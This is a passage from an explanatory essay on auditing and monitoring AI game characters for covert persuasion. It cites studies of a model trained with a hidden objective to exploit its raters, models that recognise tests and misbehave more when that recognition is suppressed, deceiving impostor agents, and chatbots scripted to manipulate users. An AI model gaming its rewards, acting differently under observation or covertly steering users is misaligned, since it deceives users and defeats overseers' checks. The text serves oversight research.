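The result also depends on which human fiction the model's writing is compared with. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the openings of human stories and compared its continuations with the originals, using a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence. In stories from *The New Yorker*, about 41% of the human sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with about 20% of the model's. The gap was only about 7 percentage points for stories from writing workshops and 6 for stories from a free self-publishing website. An investigator could therefore judge the same model badly distorted or nearly faithful. For an innkeeper character in a fantasy game, the fairest human reference is probably dialogue from other fantasy games.

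Even a human story on the same premise may not be a perfect match. In StoryScope, a model wrote a prompt based on each human story, and AI systems then wrote stories from that prompt. The AI systems were therefore following premises that the human writers had chosen for themselves, which could account for some of the differences between the human and AI stories.

Comparing models with each other avoids that problem but can't reveal a slant they all share. In 2025 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested ten models with realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. They found that the models had very similar slants. On the issues where the researchers could compare the models with American opinion, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Most of these requests were for ordinary writing. There seems to be little published research on political slant in generated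 fiction, where it could show in who is cast as the landlord or which protester turns violent.

Different models also construct stories in similar ways. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models tended to produce the same plot, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Payam (2026) used the StoryScope data to estimate how much of the similarity between models' stories comes from their prompts. He counted how often two models' stories differed in features such as plot and point of view, then compared the results for stories written from the same prompt with those for stories written from similar prompts.

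The distance for the same prompt was 39.7% smaller than for the most similar other prompt. Among the 690 prompts that had a very close match, the figure fell to 25.0%. Some of the fall may come from the unusual mix of prompts in that group, but a loosely matched comparison clearly can make an effect look larger than it is.

### From story features to persuasion

An audit can find thousands of slanted stories without showing which of them would persuade anyone. One approach is to study which features of human-written texts are associated with changed minds. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a delta symbol to comments that change their minds.

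Seven annotators labelled 620 posts and comments for whether they told a story, and smaller groups scored them for features such as suspense and curiosity (whether the text makes readers want to know what happened earlier). The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. A comment one standard deviation higher on the story score had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for length and for who wrote the comment and the original post. Deltas are rare, and a comment's chance of earning one would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. Curiosity had the strongest link of any feature, with 82% higher odds.

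These results are correlations between features of human comments and persuasion. A person who tells a story about her own divorce may also know more about divorce, and her experience gives readers a reason to believe her that they wouldn't have with a fictional innkeeper. The results also depend on how the features were coded. Surprise was associated with lower odds of a delta when the researchers scored it on a scale, but with higher odds when they coded it as present or absent. Two earlier studies of the same forum had found little connection between storytelling and persuasion. Scores like these could help investigators choose which slanted stories to test on people first, but the tests would still be necessary.

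### Simulated players

To test how an AI-played innkeeper behaves after a month of visits, which single stories can't show, investigators can have a language model play a customer with a fixed profile who visits the inn on 30 evenings. They can run hundreds of these customers, half with a mother in hospital, and code whether the innkeeper's remarks about healers become harsher over time. Each customer counts as one observation, because the innkeeper's remarks to the same customer aren't independent.

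A simulated player works reasonably well for studying the innkeeper's behaviour, since he has to respond to whatever the customer types. De Freitas and colleagues used a simulated user to test how companion apps reply to a goodbye. The method works much less well for studying whether the innkeeper changes anyone's mind. A simulated player has no mother or doctor, doesn't get bored or skip the dialogue, and may drift from its assigned profile over a long conversation.

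Simulated people are also too alike. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that when ChatGPT imitated American survey respondents, its answers were close to the real averages but varied less than real people's and changed with the wording of the prompt. A test with simulated players could therefore get the average right and still miss the few players whom the innkeeper influences strongly.

Language models are imprecise even as judges of simpler reactions. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had a model predict how much suspense or humour readers would feel, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with those of ten people. When the model's scores for two passages differed by less than 10 points, people's ratings hardly distinguished the passages. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the gap between hidden incentives and plain advice was under 5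 points, also on a 100-point scale. A simulated reader that is no more precise about beliefs than about suspense or humour could not reliably detect a gap that small.

Some researchers have models try to persuade each other in games. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) introduces a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates do jobs on a spaceship while one impostor tries to eliminate them. The players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to throw out. Eight models, all from 2024, played 640 games, and the impostors won 39% of them. One of the eight, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, tagged the discussions for 25 persuasion techniques. It found 22, including deception and shifting the burden of proof, though its agreement with human taggers was moderate (0.56).

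Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (correlation −0.24). Players under suspicion have more to argue about and are also more likely to lose, so this doesn't show that persuasion backfired. Model size made no difference to win rates.

The game also shows why models are poor substitutes for people. In 31 games, an impostor gave itself away, for example by starting a message with "As Dave the impostor", but the crewmates directly noticed in only 8 of them. Most people would probably have spotted a confession like that, so a model that fools other models may not fool a human player. The rules also require the impostor to lie, so winning shows some ability to deceive, but not that the model would mislead a player in a game that doesn't call for lying.

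### Looking for a hidden objective

Investigators with more access can look for the aim behind a slant. If a studio shares its prompts, they can read the remedy seller's instruction, but a slant that comes from training is harder to trace.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from the automated raters used in training, even by exploiting the raters' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams could study its training data and internal activations, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it.

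Later that year, Anthropic researchers had AI agents attempt the same task. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. These results come from a model with one planted objective, so they don't show how often auditors would find an objective that nobody had planted, or how often they would suspect a harmless model.

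Access to training data might reveal thousands of texts about murderous healers, while access to earlier versions of a model can show when a tendency appeared. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues compared four stages of training. About 47% of the sentences in the earliest model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories involved conflict, compared with 20% in the human originals. By the final stage, the models' share had fallen to 7.5%. Later training therefore reduced the conflict, though the study doesn't show which examples or rewards were responsible.

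Activations can reveal information a model has picked up, such as whether a player's mother is ill, but the model may not use that information. In one small model, Muthukumarana and colleagues could easily read from the activations whether a story was for a daughter or a son. They then replaced one set of activations with the other to see whether the stories would change to match. None of their 12 comparisons showed a reliable difference from a random change of the same size. The information may still have affected the stories through other parts of the model. Even so, finding the mother's illness in the activations would not prove that it shaped the innkeeper's stories.

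An audit for hidden objectives would probably miss the innkeeper's slant on medicine, because the character was tuned for long sessions and may have no objective related to it. Finding the slant would require coding the stories' content.

### What testing can miss

A slant that affects few players almost disappears in an average. Suppose the innkeeper makes healers the villains in 90% of his stories for players with a sick relative, who are 2% of all players, and in 50% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 50.8%, and an investigator would need about 61,000 stories per group to distinguish it from 50%. An investigator who thought to test players with sick relatives would need about 20 per group. Testing can therefore find a targeted slant with few stories, but only if someone guesses the target. Ten yes-or-no facts about a player make 1,024 combinations, and a slant could also depend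 on an exact phrase or date that no investigator would try.

There are more combinations to test when behavior can change over time, since an innkeeper might bring up healers only after 40 visits, or only once a player has confided in him. Simulated players can make 40 visits, but they may never write the kind of message a frightened person would send at two in the morning. The studio can also change the model or its instructions the day after an audit.

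The system may also behave differently under test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Sending a model 1,500 tidy requests about a healer and a herbalist gives it many clues that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed activations linked to recognising a test in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An investigator without access to the activations can only make the test sessions look as much like ordinary play as possible.

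The studio could also cheat without involving the model, by showing a neutral innkeeper to new accounts or visitors from data centres. Volkswagen did something similar with software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The discrepancy came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Similarly, researchers could test a game by asking real players to share records of their conversations with the innkeeper.

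## Detecting influence while people use the system

A system may behave well only when someone is testing it, a problem that monitoring real conversations avoids. The simplest monitor is a classifier, a program that reads each reply and labels it as manipulative or harmless. In the fantasy game, it could check the innkeeper's lines as they appear and warn the player or alert an investigator. Two recent experiments tested such warnings in ordinary chat.

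### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) describes an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a classifier detects flattery, bias towards a brand, claims of human experience, an unrequested topic slipped into an answer, or harmful advice. In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with GPT-4o, which had instructions to use one of these patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. Participants made a choice after each of these ten replies. Before one choice, the model praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than another nearby.

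The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 30. The table shows how often people in each group followed the model's steering and how many of the ten manipulative replies they flagged.

| Help against manipulation | Steered choices followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
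| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. People in that group chose the worse hotel 13% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had no help. Yet the group with the warning flagged hardly any more replies than people without help, and afterwards did not report noticing more manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of people flagged nothing.

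Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. A simpler explanation for the low flagging rate may be that people saw little reason to report a message their dog had just barked at. But that doesn't explain why their later ratings of the manipulation stayed the same. Either way, a studio that receives no complaints about its innkeeper can't conclude that he has no influence.

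The dog may also have made people warier in general. The classifier flagged about 87% of the replies that the researchers had scripted as manipulative, but also about a quarter of the other replies. The compliance figures cover only choices that the manipulation targeted, so they don't show whether people also turned down good suggestions.

Smith and colleagues measured beliefs instead of choices. Their interface, DISARM, labels a manipulative reply, highlights the relevant words and explains what hidden aim they may serve. In early interviews, 12 people mostly ignored a detailed side panel but read short tags under the messages. The final version therefore interrupts the user once, after the chatbot's third reply. After that, the user can choose to open the explanations and a running summary.

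In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a Gemini chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with DISARM. The difference was 12.1 points after adjusting for topic (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). About 40% of the messages from people using DISARM showed no resistance, and people who pushed back disputed the chatbot's advice about six times as often as its motives.

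A real interface would probably protect people less than DISARM did, because it would have to detect the chatbot's tactics and aims itself. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

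Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so it is also unclear whether DISARM helps people judge advice or just makes them reject it. Researchers could tell which by adding an honest chatbot and showing false warnings to some of its users.

### Predicting a change of belief

A monitor could estimate how far a conversation changes the user's mind instead of looking for tactics. Shen and colleagues collected predictions of people's belief shifts from four language models, and these correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.4. Such predictions are useful for a large group but not for one player, because even the best model, GPT-4o, was off by about 14 points on average, when the average shift was only 3.3 points.

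GPT-4o's root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 20 points. Llama 3.1's was about 22, roughly the same as predicting the average shift for everyone. Giving the models each person's age, personality and other details did not consistently help.

The models also got the average shift wrong. GPT-4o underestimated it at 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it at 5.5 and 6.1. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes random errors but not this kind of bias. A model that overestimates the effect of emotional language would predict a larger shift for an emotional innkeeper than for a calm one, even if players believed both equally. Investigators would need to survey some of the players to correct the predictions.

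Beliefs can also move back and forth during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated a claim after each of its messages. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. One group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale. The other shifted a lot early on, then drifted partway back, ending about 44 points closer.

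The overall average, about 23 points, describes neither group well. But the sorting method produces separate groups even when people differ only by degree, so these may not be two distinct kinds of people. Investigators still have reason to look at the spread of belief shifts as well as the average.

Asking a player for a rating after every line would spoil the game, and Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can affect the answers. Simulated users are a poor substitute for asking real players. When ordinary language models played the person being persuaded, their beliefs shifted more if the persuader just repeated that a claim was true or false than if GPT-5 argued for or against it. A simulator with an explicit network of related beliefs did not have this fault, but it was only slightly better at reproducing real people's final beliefs.

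### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. In 2026 Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that about 0.076% of the Claude conversations they analysed had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Suppose that this share of conversations is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity).

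A million conversations would include 760 harmful ones, and the classifier would flag 722 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,240 harmless ones, or about 9,992. Only 722 of its 10,714 flags, about 7%, would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.93%.

Existing classifiers are much less accurate. The one in AI Watchdog matched the script 92% of the time when Poonsiriwong and colleagues selected it, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. It looked useful there because more than a third of the replies were manipulative by design. If only 0.076% of replies were manipulative and its error rates stayed the same, only about one in 370 of its alarms would be correct.

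Having a second classifier review the 10,714 alarms could help. If it had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, about 87% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. In practice, an odd phrase that causes an error in one classifier will often cause an error in the other. If human reviewers disagree as often as the two researchers who labelled the DISARM replies did, they can't reliably settle such cases either.

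An imperfect classifier is more useful for tracking rates than for judging single conversations. If harmful conversations rose from 0.076% to 1% after an update, the classifier in the example would flag 1.94% of conversations instead of 1.07%. A studio with a million conversations would easily notice that change, even though it couldn't trust most of the individual flags.

Fiction makes classification harder because villains manipulate people as part of the plot. If one conversation in ten included such a character, and the classifier flagged those scenes as readily as real manipulation, it would raise about 104,000 false alarms per million conversations, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would also miss any real influence campaign that uses a villain.

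A classifier can also miss influence that involves no recognisable tactic. The innkeeper might calmly mention each night that most fevers pass without a healer, and no single line would look suspicious. A better warning sign in fiction may be a line that connects the story to the player's own life, such as a question about her mother's doctors after a tale about a murderous healer. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier that looks for such lines, and it could wrongly flag a kind character who asks about her mother.

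### A hold-out group

A hold-out experiment can detect influence without anyone having to recognise manipulation. The provider withholds a feature from a randomly chosen group of users, and an outside organisation later surveys users with and without the feature about their beliefs. In the fantasy game, most players would meet the language-model innkeeper, while the hold-out group would meet a scripted one who gives the same quests. If the first group ended up trusting doctors less than the hold-out group, the new innkeeper would be the likely cause, whether or not anyone had planned the effect.

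The studio should not write the questions, see them in advance or analyse the answers. Otherwise it could avoid topics on which its innkeeper has an effect. The survey should mix the important statements with unrelated ones and not mention the innkeeper. The analysts should fix their methods before they learn which group is which.

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

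where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in an audit of stories. A shift of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group and a shift of 0.05 about 6,300. The table shows how other choices change these numbers.

| Design | People per group for a shift of 0.2 | People per group for a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One statement, one survey | 390 | 6,300 |
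| Also adjusting for an earlier rating that correlates 0.7 with the later one | 200 | 3,200 |
| Twenty statements, with a correction for multiple tests | 750 | 11,900 |
| Whole servers assigned together, with 500 answers from each | 2,350 | 37,600 |

The average shift in beliefs can be small even when the effect on the people who were exposed is larger. If only a quarter of players talk to the innkeeper, and those players' beliefs shift by 0.2 standard deviations, the average shift across everyone assigned to him is 0.05. The analysis still has to include the players who ignored him.

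Targeted influence is harder to find. Suppose 2% of players have a sick relative and shift by 0.5 standard deviations, while nobody else shifts. The average shift is then 0.01 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. If only players with sick relatives were surveyed, it would need about 63 per group. The surveyor would have to identify these players before the random assignment, since the innkeeper could affect who mentions an illness later.

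Many players will also ignore the survey. If one in ten answers, a study that needs 6,300 answers per group has to invite 63,000 players per group. Non-response is a more serious problem if the innkeeper affects who answers. For example, players who come to distrust experts might stop replying to researchers. The surveyor should compare response rates between the groups and pay some of those who didn't reply to answer a shorter version.

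### Timing and spillover

A studio that won't withhold a feature permanently can release it in stages. It could give the innkeeper to a random half of its servers in March, survey players in May, and give it to the rest in June. Random order matters because a studio might otherwise start with its keenest players or its most profitable country. Once every server has the innkeeper, however, the studio has no unexposed group left for measuring long-term effects.

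Releasing the innkeeper to whole servers at a time also reduces spillover, because players mostly talk to others on their own server. Spillover occurs when the hold-out group hears the innkeeper's stories from other players, such as when friends repeat his advice or fans post clips of him online. This makes the groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

Assigning whole servers to groups requires a larger sample, because players who share a server also tend to share a language or a region. If 1% of the variation in beliefs lies between servers, as assumed in the last row of the table, and each server provides 500 answers, the required sample is about six times as large. An experiment to detect a shift of 0.05 would then need about 75 servers per group. Clips on a public video site would still reach both groups.

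Detecting a sleeper effect, in which influence grows after the exposure, requires at least two surveys, one soon after the exposure and another a month or more later. The hold-out group must stay unexposed until the second survey is complete. If different players answer each time, the study needs about 12,500 players per group at each survey to detect growth of 0.05 standard deviations. That is twice as many as a single survey would need to detect a difference of that size, because the estimate of growth combines the uncertainty of both surveys.

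Any sleeper effect might appear only after players stop meeting the innkeeper. The studio could randomly remove him for some players after two months and have the surveyor question them a month later. These players would have forgotten more about him than those who still met him, so this would better test whether forgetting the source strengthens a belief.

### Consent and independence

Withholding an innkeeper from some players is easier to justify than adding a slant to measure its effect. Players could agree in advance to meet randomly chosen versions of characters and answer surveys for research, without knowing which version they have. The researchers would explain the experiment afterwards. They should decide beforehand which results would make them stop early, such as a rise in the number of players who put off medical care.

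Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, without telling the forum's users or getting their consent. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish the results.

The experiments that academics and Meta ran together around the 2020 US election are a precedent for collaboration between a company and outside researchers. They changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Replacing the usual feed with a chronological one for three months had no detectable effect on polarisation. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta for access and information.

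Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later found that Facebook had changed its standard feed during the study, which altered the baseline for the comparison. A studio could cause the same problem by making its innkeeper more cautious halfway through an experiment. The studio should therefore record every change to the model and its instructions, and give the surveyor a copy.

Outside researchers can run a weaker version without the company's help by recruiting players and paying a random half of them to stay away from the game for a month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections, and found that people who stayed away knew less about the news and were less polarised. In a game, this design would measure the combined effect of everything players give up, including their friends there, rather than the effect of the innkeeper alone.

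### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has no exception for fiction.

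A small belief shift would not meet this test, but a hold-out experiment that also measured behaviour could supply much of the evidence. If 12% of players who met the innkeeper put off seeing a doctor about a serious symptom, compared with 9% of the hold-out group, about 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would show that the innkeeper changed some players' decisions, but not which players would have seen a doctor without him. The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so evidence of a group effect may be enough.

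Investigators would still have to show how the remedy seller did it. His instruction would be strong evidence of a deceptive technique. To test whether secrecy impaired players' decisions, researchers could reveal who had paid for the innkeeper's stories to a random half of the players and compare their choices with those of the other half. Investigators would also need medical evidence that the delays were dangerous.

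The innkeeper whose slant came from training that rewarded long sessions is a harder case. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines acknowledge that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it. A studio that knew about the slant and left it in place would presumably be in a weaker position than one that had looked for it and tried to remove it.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and deals mainly with dangers other than influence on beliefs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. The law doesn't require operators to measure changes in belief or to name a sponsor.

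It also exempts game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. An innkeeper character that asks about a player's mother in hospital probably isn't exempt, but it would count as a companion chatbot only if it could meet a player's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated visits.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to addressing covert influence than the Californian law does. It prohibited using emotional traps or misleading information to push users into unreasonable decisions, and required companion services to let users leave easily. It also called for a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. A regulator would still need a way to tell whether a character's stories had led users to those decisions.

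Researchers have limited rights to see the conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so most games and companion apps are not covered. Regulators can demand more information than researchers can. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

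Users can also donate their records to researchers, and people in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. But a player who suspects the innkeeper may be more willing to share her conversations than one who trusts him, and a player with an intimate companion may not share anything. Donated records can therefore show how a system affects some users, but they are unreliable for estimating how often those effects occur.

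### Monitoring private role-play

People use role-play to explore fears, sexual fantasies and beliefs that they wouldn't admit to friends. Monitoring every line could expose them, or make them too cautious to play freely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They also point out that monitoring could reveal which users are easiest to steer, information that a manipulative company would want.

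The researchers propose running the classifier on the user's own device, separate from the chatbot, and having outsiders audit the monitor too. They chose a model with publicly available weights for this reason, though their prototype still sent conversations to their server. A monitor that never sends data out can warn one player, but it can't reveal that a character is telling many other players the same story.

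Devices could instead randomize some of their answers. Each would give its true answer half the time and a random yes or no the other half, so a single report would reveal little about the device's owner. Investigators would know roughly how many random yeses to expect and could subtract them from the total. With 100,000 devices, they could estimate the share of players who had received a certain kind of message to within about half a percentage point. That is accurate enough to detect a slant that affects 5% of players, but not one that affects 0.076%.

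In Anthropic's Clio system, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, a language model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and analysts see only large enough groups of similar summaries. Users still have to trust the provider, which processes their private conversations. The minimum group size protects people with unusual conversations, but it could also hide a campaign aimed at a few people.

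A hold-out experiment intrudes less because nobody has to read the role-play. The studio knows which innkeeper each player met, and the surveyor knows what each player believes about medicine. They can match their records using random codes, so that the studio never sees an individual's answers and the surveyor never sees a conversation. If the groups' beliefs differed and researchers wanted to find out why, they could ask a small number of players for permission to read their conversations.
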